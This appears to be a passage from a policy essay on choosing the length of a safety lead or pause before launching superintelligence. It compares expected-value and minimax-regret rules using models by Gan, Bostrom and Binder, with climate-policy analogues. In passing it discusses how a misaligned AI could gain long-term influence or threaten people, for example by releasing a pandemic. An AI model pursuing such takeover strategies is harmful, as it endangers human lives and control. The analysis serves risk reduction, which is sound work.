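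Some ways of slowing down make things more dangerous. A monthly limit on the leader's risk raises the combined risk from 80 to 97 percent, and a rule that researchers may use only older models raises it to 87 percent. Both slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up, with a similarly powerful system but less safety knowledge. This weakens the case for waiting until the last stage to slow down, unless the leader can also hold back the follower.

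Gan's percentages describe a scenario, not a forecast, in which the leader's own AI carries a 75 percent risk at full speed and takeoff lasts 18 months. If takeoff lasts 36 months, a pause of about 12 months leaves a 49 percent risk even when it starts on the best date. The follower in these simulations also keeps to a fixed plan, so it cannot become more cautious when the leader slows down, or gamble as in Stafford and colleagues' model.

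### What a held lead buys

A lead held in reserve gives its owner a larger share of resources. Suppose the resources of two projects double every six months, and one project is L months ahead on the same growth path. Its share of their combined resources is

share = 2^(L/6) / (1 + 2^(L/6))

A 12-month lead means four times as many resources, or an 80 percent share. If the project spends eight of those months, it keeps four and its share falls to 61 percent. Spending the first month lowers the share by 1.9 percentage points, and spending the twelfth lowers it by 2.9. The illustration leaves out this loss, which is reasonable for a project that only wants to prevent a catastrophe, but a government that also wants influence over what follows should count it separately.

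The formula assumes equal growth, and a lead in model quality can differ greatly from a lead in resources. The United States has 16 times China's computing power, or 94 percent of the two countries' total. The formula translates this into a 24-month lead, but US models are only about six or seven months ahead.

A larger share matters if influence over the future is roughly proportional to resources. In 2019, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect this, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption. He assumed that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain long-term influence, people with similar resources could use an equivalent one. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes guarantee at least a draw by copying the opponent's best strategy. If the assumption holds, careful developers with 80 percent of the resources should end up with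 about 80 percent of the influence, even if misaligned AI controls the rest.

Christiano also discussed ways the assumption could fail. People can copy a strategy only if they have AI that is capable and trustworthy, so developers who must restrict their systems get less from the same resources. People also need food, air and a habitable planet. A misaligned AI that needs none of these could threaten or destroy them, and people could not usefully do the same. It might also manipulate people, and people may not know what they want from the distant future.

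The most serious of these objections for choosing a lead is that people are physically fragile. A rival AI with 20 percent of resources may not need to outcompete the careful project if it can release a pandemic. A large share of resources helps only if the careful project uses it to build defences or to stop dangerous systems before they spread.

### How seeking a pause can backfire

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14 ways that a pause, or the attempt to get one, could do harm. Some can happen even if no pause follows. If calls for a pause are ignored and no disaster happens, later warnings may lose credibility. Campaigning for a pause could also intensify the race by drawing governments' attention to the strategic importance of AI. It could radicalise some supporters and make careful policy harder to pass, or lead AI companies to play down the risk and cut the influence and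 funding of safety researchers.

A pause could come too early, and people might then decide that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help more. Badly designed rules could replace useful safety work with paperwork and slow harmless applications. Development might continue in secret or move to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative countries, which would shrink the lead that the pause was meant to use. Some countries might cheat on an international agreement, and accusations of cheating could lead to conflict.

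A pause could also harm society more widely. It could cause a recession, and people who expect less from the future may fight harder over what there is. Enforcing a pause might require a powerful system of control that pushes governments towards totalitarianism.

Bostrom considers many of these outcomes quite plausible but gives no probabilities for them, so they do not translate directly into a shorter lead. He also mentions that a failed campaign could help by bringing more money to safety research, as a more acceptable alternative to pausing, and by encouraging the world to prepare more seriously for advanced AI.

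## Choosing the lead by expected value

An adviser with estimates of the four inputs can calculate the lead with the lowest expected loss. This method treats a 10 percent chance of catastrophe as ten times as bad as a 1 percent chance. It also weights every estimate, including those that critics like Narayanan and Kapoor would not trust at all.

### The best lead

In the illustration, a lead of L months leads to this loss:

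loss = p0·exp(−kL) + cL

One more month lowers the remaining risk by about k·p0·exp(−kL) and adds c to the harm of delay. The project should stop when the two are equal:

k·p0·exp(−kL) = c

Dividing both sides by k·p0 and taking logarithms gives the best lead, L*:

L* = (1/k) × ln(p0·k/c)

If p0·k is smaller than c, the logarithm is negative and the best lead is zero, because even the first month does more harm than good. This is the case for any zero-lead risk below c/k, which is 0.001/0.05, or 2 percent, in the illustration. For the expert who says 5 percent, the calculation is

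L* = 20 × ln(0.05 × 50) ≈ 18.3 months

The table gives the results for all five experts. The losses are in percentage points of catastrophe probability.

| Zero-lead risk | Best lead with no limit | Best lead with 12 months available | Loss with no lead | Loss with 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 months | 0 months | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 18.3 months | 12 months | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 25% | 50.5 months | 12 months | 25.0 | 14.9 |
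| 75% | 72.5 months | 12 months | 75.0 | 42.4 |
| 99% | 78.0 months | 12 months | 99.0 | 55.5 |

The pooled estimates of 41 and 33 percent give best leads of about 60 and 56 months.

Above the 2 percent threshold, the best lead grows only with the logarithm of the risk. Doubling the risk adds 13.9 months, the time research takes to halve it. The expert at 99 percent estimates about 20 times as much risk as the expert at 5 percent but wants a lead only about four times as long. Both would stop when the remaining risk has fallen to 2 percent, and they disagree only about how long that will take.

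Because the lead can be at most 12 months, even this disagreement disappears. Twelve months of research lower a risk of 3.6 percent to 2 percent, so everyone who starts above about 3.6 percent wants all 12 months, while someone at 3 percent wants about eight. Four of the five experts therefore give the same advice, and the choice between the two pooled estimates makes no difference. An adviser who is almost certain that the expert at 0.5 percent is right should still prefer 12 months to none if there is more than a 2.2 percent chance that the expert at 99 percent is right instead.

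The experts still disagree about how much the lead is worth, which affects how hard a government should work to enlarge it. If a thirteenth month became available, using it would lower the loss by about 0.03 points at one expert's estimate of 5 percent, one point at the average estimate of 41 percent, and 2.5 points at another expert's estimate of 99 percent. A measure that adds a month to the lead but raises the risk by half a point, perhaps by making a rival more hostile, would be worthwhile at the average estimate but not at 5 percent.

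### Binder's stopping condition

Published models of when to launch superintelligence have much the same structure. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarises Binder's 2021 model, in which humanity faces a background risk of extinction until it launches superintelligence, and the launch carries a single additional risk that safety work reduces. In this model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

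Humanity reaches a good future only if it survives until the launch and the launch succeeds. Waiting a month lowers the chance of surviving by the background hazard, h. It also raises the chance of a successful launch, 1 − p, by a proportion k·p/(1 − p), where p is the remaining risk. Setting the two equal gives the risk at which to launch:

p = h/(h + k)

With a background hazard of 0.001 a month and k at 0.05, this is 1.96 percent, almost the same as the illustration's 2 percent. On this model, the loss from a month of delay is therefore the monthly chance of a disaster that safe superintelligence would have prevented.

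The condition also shows why decision-makers would launch at different levels of risk. Suppose safety work removes about 10 percent of the remaining launch risk each year. If the background risk of human extinction is 0.1 percent a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk falls to about 1 percent. A government that cares only about its own country, and estimates a 1 percent chance each year that the country will be destroyed, would launch at about 9 percent.

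Gan describes the earlier formula for the value of a month as a version of the same trade-off.

### Bostrom's basic model

Bostrom uses years of life for people alive today instead of the survival of humanity. Let m0 be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1 in 40), m1 the yearly chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and r the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the launch risk. The expected number of years is highest if the launch takes place after

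t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

This is nearly the same formula as L*. The difference m0 − m1, about 0.2 percentage points a month, replaces the term for the loss from a month of delay. The extra m0 in the numerator makes the best delay slightly longer, because the loss from a month of delay shrinks as the launch gets riskier.

The table gives some of the best delays that Bostrom calculates.

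| Risk removed per year | 1% initial risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | none | none | none | never launch |
| 1% | none | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | none | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | none | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | none | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

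The 50 percent row is closest to the illustration, in which a year of research removes 45 percent of the risk. Its delays are shorter, mainly because Bostrom assumes twice as great a loss from each year of delay. At an initial risk of 99 percent, for example, the best delay is 4.9 years, compared with 6.5 in the illustration. But the advice is similar when only 12 months are available, since anyone who puts the initial risk above about 7 percent would use all of them.

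An early launch is best when research is very fast or very slow, because fast research soon removes most of the risk and very slow research removes too little to justify waiting. The best delay is longest when research is slow but still useful. At an initial risk of 50 percent, the best delay is zero if research removes 1 percent of the risk a year, 9.4 years if it removes 10 percent, and 1.7 years if it removes 90 percent.

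When safety research is less productive, a fixed limit on risk makes the developer wait longer, because it must keep working until it meets the limit. A developer that minimises expected loss may instead stop waiting and accept the danger. In Gan's scenario, the hazard of the final model without new safety knowledge is about 57 times the limit. If the developer gave all its computing power to safety research, it would need at least 17.2 months to reduce the hazard to the limit, and twice as long if research were half as productive.

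The risk remaining at the best time to launch can be large. In one version of Bostrom's model, people discount future years by 3 percent annually, expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, and dislike gambling with their lifespan. If safety work removes 50 percent of the risk a year, they should launch at a risk of about 4 percent, whether the initial risk was 20 percent or 99 percent. If it removes 10 percent a year, those who start at 50 percent or more should launch at about 21 percent. If it removes 1 percent a year, those who start at 80 percent or more should launch at about 60 percent. Many people would see these results as a reason to reject the method, or at least the weight Bostrom gives to the harm of delay.

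The discount rate matters most when research is slow. If the initial risk is 50 percent and research removes 1 percent of the risk a year, a 3 percent discount rate raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. Discounting makes the distant centuries of a long life count for less, so people lose less by postponing them. When research removes 50 percent of the risk a year, the same discount rate barely changes the delay. An adviser can therefore mostly leave out the discount rate when progress is near the illustration's rate.

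### Delays when progress slows down

The basic model assumes that research removes the same share of the remaining risk every year, unlike Bostrom's phased model, in which progress is fastest just after AGI arrives. The table gives the best length of pause after AGI arrives for four of his eight scenarios. The initial risk is the risk of launching AGI today if it already existed.

| Time until AGI, and risk removed per year before it | 1% initial risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
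|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI exists now | none | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years, 5% | none | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 years, 5% | none | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years, 10% | none | none | none | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

Pauses are often shorter here than in the basic model, partly because research before AGI removes some of the danger. If research cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent each year, an initial risk of 99 percent falls to about 12 percent after 20 years.

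The same few pause lengths recur because they mark the ends of the phases. The first burst ends after 3.6 months, the next phase after 1.3 years, and the slower one after 6.3 years. When progress suddenly slows, another month of pause often stops being worthwhile, even for people with very different estimates of the risk. If AGI existed now, for example, someone who put the initial risk at 20 percent and someone who put it at 50 percent would both pause for 1.3 years. The adviser may therefore learn more by asking when progress is likely to slow than by refining the risk estimates.

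Bostrom's phases can also replace the constant k in the illustration, with the loss from each month of delay still set at 0.1 points. If the slower phase removes 5 percent of the risk a year, the five experts' best leads become 0, 3.6, 15.6, 75.6 and 75.6 months. The best lead for the average estimate of 41 percent falls from 60 months to 15.6, but it jumps to 75.6 if the slower phase removes 10 percent a year. The advice for a project with 12 months changes less. Using all 12 is still best for everyone whose estimate is above about 7 percent, but the expert at 5 percent now wants only 3.6.

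In some of Bostrom's scenarios, people can also speed up the arrival of AGI. In one case, AGI would otherwise be ten years away, the initial risk is 20 percent, and research before AGI arrives removes 5 percent of the risk a year. The best plan is then to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which leaves a risk of about 10 percent at launch. Waiting ten years for AGI and then pausing for 3.6 months would lower the risk to about 8 percent, but the launch would come nine years later. Someone who would accept less than about 0.02 percentage points of risk to avoid a month of delay should prefer to wait. This might include a government that cares strongly about future generations.

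### When one average risk misleads

An adviser can replace the five risk estimates with their average only because the illustration assumes the same return on lead for every expert. Averaging fails if the most pessimistic experts also expect the least from safety research. An expert who puts the zero-lead risk at 99 percent and k at 0.005 thinks a 12-month lead would remove 5.8 percentage points of risk. An expert who puts them at 5 percent and 0.1 thinks the same lead would remove 3.5 points. The first expert's risk estimate is about 20 times the second's, but the benefit they expect from the lead is less than twice as large.

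The table gives the five experts invented rates of this kind.

| Zero-lead risk | Return on lead (k) | Risk removed by 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.3 points |
| 5% | 0.1 | 3.5 points |
| 25% | 0.05 | 11.3 points |
| 75% | 0.02 | 16.0 points |
| 99% | 0.005 | 5.8 points |
| Average of the five results | | 7.4 points |
| Result for the average inputs (41% and 0.055) | | 19.8 points |

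The adviser should calculate the loss for each expert, using that expert's own risk and rate, and then average the losses. Averaging the risks and rates first makes the lead look almost three times as valuable as it is.

The reason is that the benefit of the first month is the product of p0 and k, and the average of a product depends on how its parts vary together:

average of p0·k = (average p0 × average k) + covariance of p0 and k

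The covariance is negative when people with high risk estimates have low estimates of k. In this example, the product of the averages is 2.2 points for the first month, but the covariance is about −1.5 points, so the benefit is about 0.8 points.

The project should still use all 12 months, because even the last month removes about five times as much risk as is needed to justify it. But the case for the lead is weaker and depends less on the most pessimistic expert. In the original illustration, an adviser torn between the experts at 0.5 and 99 percent would prefer 12 months to none if they gave the pessimist at least a 2.2 percent chance of being right. If the pessimist's k is 0.005 instead of 0.05, that threshold rises to about 18 percent.

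Without the 12-month limit, averaging the inputs gives a best lead of about 57 months, which is too short, since averaging the losses gives 102. The experts who expect slow progress think a lot of danger would remain after 57 months and that each further month would be worth the wait. The expert at 99 percent with k at 0.005 would alone choose to wait about 27 years. This resembles the position of Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty with no end date, though Bostrom observes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

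An even more pessimistic expert would want no lead. If the zero-lead risk is 99 percent and k is below about 0.001, the first month reduces risk by less than 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to justify waiting. This expert might well support a permanent ban but see no use in a safety lead, so the adviser should not count such an estimate as support for a longer lead.

### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

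A general objection to expected value is that a large enough stake can dominate a decision, however small its probability. In the illustration, if all future people counted equally, a month of delay would be as bad as only about 0.00000001 percentage points of risk. The threshold for wanting a lead would then fall from 2 percent to about 2 in a billion, and someone who put the zero-lead risk at 1 in 100 million would want a lead of more than two and a half years. Nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to tell whether it is above or below such a threshold, so the decision would effectively depend on the size of the future, whatever the evidence about AI.

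Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism. A fanatical theory prefers any chance, however small, of a sufficiently large benefit to a certain benefit of moderate size. In the best-known example, Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises someone an enormous reward for their wallet. The promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger can always make the reward large enough to outweigh the doubt.

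One reply is that the probabilities in the AI debate are not tiny. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that society routinely prevents or insures against one-in-a-million risks, and argues that risks at least this likely should not raise worries about Pascal's mugging. Even the most optimistic expert in the illustration puts the risk at 1 in 200.

However, this reply uses the wrong probability. Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that the relevant probability is the chance that an action makes a difference. A person could be 99 percent sure of catastrophe and still think safety research almost useless. If k were 0.00000001, a 12-month lead would have about a 1 in 8 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. Thornley thinks work on AI safety has a large enough chance of making a difference, because AI development is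 concentrated in a few hands and many people could influence the decision-makers. The 12-month lead in the illustration also has a large enough chance. It would have about a 1 in 440 chance of preventing a catastrophe on the most optimistic expert's estimate, and about 1 in 44 at a zero-lead risk of 5 percent.

A larger future also does not necessarily justify a longer delay, because delay can endanger the same future as a failed launch. *With the future of the world in your hands*, which discusses how long to think before an important decision, illustrates this with a bet. The player starts with a 50 percent chance of winning, and thinking raises it toward 95 percent, closing half the remaining gap every ten years. If the winnings would otherwise grow by 30 percent a year, the player should think for three years, and if they would grow by 100 percent, for one year. The answer is the same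 whether the bet is for one dollar or a million, because a larger stake increases both the value of thinking and the loss from waiting.

In Bostrom's model, too, if research removes 50 percent of the risk a year and nobody discounts the future, people should launch superintelligence immediately only when the risk is below about 3.4 percent. Even if life after superintelligence were infinitely good, this threshold would rise only to about 3.5 percent, because a failed launch would destroy the same infinite benefit.

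The stakes cancel unless a catastrophe would destroy the whole future while delay would harm only people alive today. That is why a month of delay counted for almost nothing. Even a small danger to humanity during the delay changes this. With the 0.1 percent yearly chance of another irreversible disaster from the earlier example, Binder's condition puts the threshold at about 0.17 percent, however large the future is. This is low enough for the most optimistic expert to want a lead, but far above 2 in a billion.

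Other critics doubt that the stakes are as large as people claim. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post, objects to giving very high estimates of the future's value a modest probability without any new argument for them. It quotes another blogger, who gives a 0.01 percent chance to an estimate that 10^52 happy people could live in the future. Lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10^20 would then create 10^28 lives in expectation. Because the estimate is so large, giving it even a 0.01 percent chance almost determines the result, so anyone who does this needs a reason for choosing that chance.

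The adviser could also reject expected value for extreme cases, but the alternatives have serious problems of their own. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of risky choices has at least one of three unattractive features:

- A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain benefit for a tiny enough chance of an enormous one.
- A timid theory allows people to pass up an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
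- A non-transitive theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

A series of trades shows the difficulty. Suppose someone can trade a guaranteed benefit for a 99 percent chance of one ten times as large. They can then repeat the trade, each time multiplying the benefit by ten and the probability by 0.99. Each trade looks like an improvement, so refusing it seems timid. But after 2,000 trades, the chance of receiving anything is about 2 in a billion. Someone who thinks every trade was an improvement must either prefer this gamble to the original guaranteed benefit or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better.

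Philosophers disagree about which of these features is easiest to accept. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that fanaticism is better than the alternatives, partly because people who reject it may have to let distant events they cannot affect influence their practical judgements. Jacob Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, considers it wrong to give up a guaranteed, moderate benefit for an action that will almost certainly fail. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a middle position that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks but excludes the most comprehensive forms of both fanaticism and its opposite.

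An adviser choosing a 12-month lead does not have to settle this dispute. Bostrom's figure of 0.2 points a month counts only people alive today, and at that rate both pooled estimates in the illustration still support the full 12 months. A decision-maker who gives future generations no weight would therefore make the same choice.

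## Choosing the lead by minimax regret

An adviser who averages losses has to decide how much weight each expert deserves, and no expert has a record that could settle it. Minimax regret needs no weights. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951, and the economist Charles Manski has since become one of its main advocates in public policy. The adviser first works out the regret of every lead under every credible estimate of the risk:

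regret = loss from this lead − loss from the best lead at that risk

The adviser then finds each lead's largest regret and recommends the lead for which it is smallest.

Manski's case for the rule begins with the difficulty of choosing weights. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) points out that climate scientists have no reliable way to weight competing models. A simple average assumes without reason that the models are equally good, and a model that fits past data well may still forecast badly. Weighting forecasters of AI catastrophe is even harder than weighting climate models.

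DeCanio and colleagues also hope that people who disagree could accept the result. Each person can see how far a policy falls short of the one they would have chosen, and the rule minimizes the largest of these shortfalls.

### The calculation

In the illustration, if the expert who says 0.5 percent is right, the best lead is zero, and a long one needlessly delays the benefits of AI. If the expert who says 99 percent is right, the best lead is 78 months, and a short one leaves danger that more research would have removed. The table gives the regret of several leads in percentage points of catastrophe probability, assuming for now that the project has no deadline.

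| Lead in months | Risk 0.5% | 5% | 25% | 75% | 99% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 17.9 | 65.8 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 7.9 | 33.1 | 45.7 | 45.7 |
| 24 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 15.7 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 36 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 6.7 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 47.2 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 60 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 78 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 7.3 |

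A lead of about 47 months minimizes the largest regret. At that length, the most optimistic and most pessimistic experts would each regret the choice by 4.3 points. A longer lead would increase the optimist's regret, and a shorter one would increase the pessimist's.

The adviser can find this point directly. Let a be the lowest credible risk and b the highest, and let V(a) and V(b) be the losses from the best leads at those risks. The two regrets are equal when

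a·exp(−kL) + cL − V(a) = b·exp(−kL) + cL − V(b)

The term for the harm of delay, cL, is the same on both sides and cancels, which leaves

L = (1/k) × ln[(b − a) / (V(b) − V(a))]

At a risk of 0.5 percent, the best lead is zero and V(a) is 0.005. At 99 percent, 78 months of delay count as a loss of 0.078 and the remaining risk is 0.020, so V(b) is 0.098. The lead is therefore

L = 20 × ln(0.985 / 0.093) ≈ 47.2 months

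If only 12 months are available, V(b) is 0.555, the loss from using all 12. The formula then gives 11.6 months, with a largest regret of 0.94 points.

An adviser should probably recommend the full 12 months anyway. Using the last 11 days raises the largest regret only from 0.94 to 0.97 points, and it lowers the expected loss by 0.37 points if the five experts are equally likely to be right.

The formula needs no weights, because the adviser compares each lead with the best choice under one estimate at a time and never combines the results. But the answer, 47 months, is also the best lead for someone who puts the risk at 21 percent, which is the average estimate with weights of about 21 percent on the pessimist and 79 percent on the optimist. Equal weights on all five experts gave a longer lead of about 60 months. Minimax regret is therefore not always the more cautious method, since it counts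 needless delay as a mistake too.

### Applications to climate policy

Governments also have to choose climate policies using models that disagree, and economists have tested minimax regret more thoroughly on climate policy than on AI. Much of the disagreement is about the discount rate, because a high rate gives distant climate damage very little weight. The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed publicly about how fast to cut emissions, largely because Stern used a much lower discount rate.

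DeCanio and colleagues combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 percent, into 42 possible descriptions of the world. They calculated the best policy for each and added a 43rd policy of not cutting emissions at all. They worked out every policy's regret in all 42 cases, and repeated the exercise for nine combinations of assumptions about the costs of climate damage and of cutting emissions. The policy with the smallest maximum regret was always one calculated with a discount rate of 2 percent, near the bottom of the range. In seven of the nine combinations, it kept peak warming below 2°C.

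A rule that balances two mistakes can thus give an answer far from the middle. In *Minimax regret discounting*, Iverson (2013) shows that minimax regret weighs doing too much and doing too little equally, yet the resulting policy looks like that of a planner whose discount rate falls over time towards the lowest one considered. With Stern's and Nordhaus's rates, it falls to Stern's, the lower of the two, in just under 200 years.

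Planners can also include uncertainty about what they value. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) describes an earlier study by Iverson that varied the weight on environmental and growth objectives as well as climate sensitivity and the damage from warming. *Precaution and proportionality in the management of global environmental change* (Iverson and Perrings, 2012) suggests showing such trade-offs to negotiating countries, which often disagree about how much cost a precaution justifies. An adviser on AI could similarly show experts a table of regrets, so that each sees how a compromise looks from their own point of view.

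The newest application, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026), covers many more models. It combines published assumptions about the economy, the climate, damage and the cost of cutting emissions in 100 ways, finds the best policy for each combination and tests that policy in all the others. The policy with the smallest maximum regret ends net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy that gives the 100 combinations equal weight.

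In this study, emitting 500 billion tonnes more carbon than would have been best causes about four times as much regret, on average, as emitting 500 billion tonnes too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases.

However, aversion to the single largest regret does not explain the thirty-year gap, because emissions still ended in 2050 when Rennels and colleagues minimised average regret instead. With equal weights, the policy with the lowest average regret should also have the highest average welfare if both calculations use the same scale and the same list of policies. The equal-weight policy was not on the list of 100, so the gap is probably due partly to the list or to how the study measures welfare.

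Because the regrets are lopsided, an adviser can also include an extreme view without letting it decide the policy. *The Agnostic's Response to Climate Deniers* (van der Ploeg and Rezai, 2017) includes a model in which human emissions have no effect on temperature. If that model were right, pricing carbon would waste the equivalent of 7 percent of a year's world output. If mainstream climate science is right, failing to price carbon would lose 17 percent. Minimax regret therefore favours a carbon price, even with the deniers' model included. In a version where damage rises faster with temperature, the regret is 12 percent for pricing carbon and 189 percent for failing to price it.

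### Choosing compute shares before the technology is known

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies the rule to a decision much closer to choosing a lead. Before anyone knows how safety research works, a regulator has to fix the shares of an AI developer's computing power that go to capability research, safety research and customers. The shares then stay constant throughout the takeoff period.

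Gan considers 13 possible safety technologies. In some, safety research is only a quarter or half as productive as expected, or half of early knowledge no longer helps by the end. In others, danger continues after the takeoff period. Three include capability spillover, where safety work also makes models more capable. In these, a unit of computing power spent on safety speeds up capability as much as a fifth of a unit spent on capability research would.

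The regulator limits how much service customers lose and may not delay any level of capability by more than 12 months. Regret is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is than under the best constant shares, chosen by someone who knew the technology. Gan checks every combination of shares in steps of half a percentage point. The table gives the results for three limits on lost services, each a fraction of what customers would receive during a full-speed takeoff. The second column shows whether customers can use capability research's computing power after takeoff, when the research no longer needs it.

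| Limit on lost services | Can customers use the freed computing power? | Safety share chosen | Largest regret without spillover | Largest regret overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | Yes | 14.5% | 0.00 points | 5.90 points |
| 11.5% | No | 14.0% | 0.15 points | 4.86 points |
| 34.5% | Yes | 30.5% | 0.28 points | 6.52 points |
| 34.5% | No | 27.0% | 0.10 points | 7.37 points |
| 69.1% | Yes | 41.5% | 0.17 points | 7.78 points |
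| 69.1% | No | 41.0% | 0.17 points | 8.36 points |

Committing early has almost no downside unless safety work also advances capability. Without that spillover, the regulator knows in advance how much each set of shares will cost customers and how much delay it will cause. Although the technology affects how dangerous each option is, it has little effect on which one is safest.

With spillover, extra safety research speeds up development, so customers lose less than the regulator expected. A regulator who had known this would have chosen more safety work. In the first row of the table, finding out whether spillover exists would cut the largest regret from 5.90 points to zero, but finding out whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

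The chosen shares have small regrets but can still leave a high risk of catastrophe. With the first row's shares, the probability of catastrophe is 58 percent under the standard technology and 99.25 percent if danger continues at full strength after takeoff. Regret is zero in both cases because the best constant shares would leave the same risk. Gan also warns that differences in probability shrink when every option is close to 100 percent, so measuring regret in hazard could change the ranking.

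The comparison also leaves out policies that change over time. When the technology is known and customers give up the computing power, moving safety research towards the start of takeoff lowers the risk from about 58 to 51 percent. The regulator therefore loses far more by keeping the shares constant than by not knowing the technology, at least when there is no spillover.

### How one expert can decide the answer

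The most obvious weakness of the formula for the lead is that it uses only the lowest and highest estimates. At any given lead, the loss rises in a straight line with the zero-lead risk. The lowest achievable loss also rises with the risk but flattens out, because people who knew the risk was high would choose a longer lead. Regret is the gap between these two losses, so it is always largest at one end of the range of estimates. The adviser could therefore remove the experts who said 5, 25 and 75 percent, or add a thousand more who agree with them, and the answer would still be 47 months.

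Suppose 99 experts put the risk of misalignment at 0.5 percent and one puts it at 99 percent. Their average is about 1.5 percent, which is too low to justify any lead by expected value. Minimax regret still gives a lead of 47 months, or 11.6 months if only 12 are available. It gives the same leads if 99 experts say 99 percent and one says 0.5 percent.

A defender of minimax regret can reply that an adviser who trusts the majority already has usable weights and does not need the rule. It is meant for people who cannot defend any weights, and the number of experts who agree is poor evidence if most of the 99 learned their views from each other. This defence is reasonable for a panel of five chosen to span the range of opinion, but much weaker when a large group has examined an extreme estimate and rejected it for good reasons.

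The lowest and highest risk estimates also no longer determine the lead by themselves when experts disagree about how much a longer lead reduces risk. With the previous section's invented rates, which differ between the five experts, and 12 months available, minimax regret gives a lead of 11.3 months. The optimist and the expert at 75 percent determine this figure, because the expert at 99 percent expects so little from research that a shorter lead would hardly matter. An adviser should therefore calculate regret for every expert rather than assume that the highest risk estimate produces the largest regret.

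### How the list of options changes the ranking

Regret depends on the best available alternative, so adding an option can change the order of two others. Suppose that an international agreement in the illustration could give the project a lead of either four or five years. The five-year lead has the smaller maximum regret. Somebody then proposes having no lead at all:

| Leads on the list | Largest regret of 48 months | Largest regret of 60 months | Recommendation |
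|---|---|---|---|
| 48 and 60 months | 2.9 points | 1.2 points | 60 months |
| 0, 48 and 60 months | 4.3 points | 5.5 points | 48 months |

The new option has a maximum regret of 88 points, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But the most optimistic expert thinks it is much better than the other two, so adding it raises that expert's regret for both. With the first list, the expert regrets only the extra year of delay in choosing the five-year lead over the four-year one, but with the second, the expert regrets the whole delay. Expected value never produces such a reversal, because each lead's average loss doesn't depend on the other options.

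Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, offer a partial answer. They want decision theory to improve the choices people actually face, while some other theorists value consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake. A government faces one real list of leads, so what it would have chosen from another list may not matter.

The reply assumes that nobody can manipulate the list of options. In a negotiation, a delegate who wanted a lead of four years instead of five could get it by proposing an option that everyone would reject. An adviser can largely prevent this by including every lead from zero to the longest one available. A delegate could then add an option only by showing that a longer lead is possible.

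The lead that minimizes the largest regret still depends on the longest lead available. It is 11.6 months if 12 are available, 22.7 if 24 are, and 47.2 if there is no limit. A 12-month limit also lowers the largest regret from 4.3 points to 0.94, although it makes the project worse off. Regret is low because no choice within 12 months would have done much better, but on the most pessimistic estimate the risk is still 55 percent. An adviser should report the remaining risk next to the regret, and should not use low regret as a reason to stop looking for ways to extend the lead.

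### Deciding which estimates are credible

The adviser no longer has to weight the experts but still has to decide whose estimates to include. Dominitz and Manski describe errors in both directions. If the list of possibilities is too short, some options will look clearly inferior when they are not. If it is too long, the adviser will keep options that better information would have ruled out. They admit that words such as "credible" are hard to define, and they do not offer a test. The following procedure is one way to make the decision less arbitrary:

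1. Pair each zero-lead risk with the same expert's return on lead, so that the list contains only combinations that somebody holds.
2. Leave out estimates that come without any reasoning.
3. Ask informed people who disagree with an estimate whether they can rule it out, rather than whether they find it likely. Keep it unless they can identify a false premise or contrary evidence.
4. Settle the list before calculating any leads, because people who know how an estimate affects the answer may judge its credibility accordingly.
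5. Recalculate without the highest estimate and then without the lowest, and spend any further review on whichever one changes the answer more.

The last step shows how much the choice of lead depends on the disputed estimates. The table keeps the lowest estimate in the illustration, 0.5 percent, and removes the others, starting with the highest.

| Highest credible estimate | Lead with no limit | Lead with 12 months available |
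|---|---|---|
| 99% | 47.2 months | 11.6 months |
| 75% | 42.8 months | 11.5 months |
| 25% | 26.4 months | 10.6 months |
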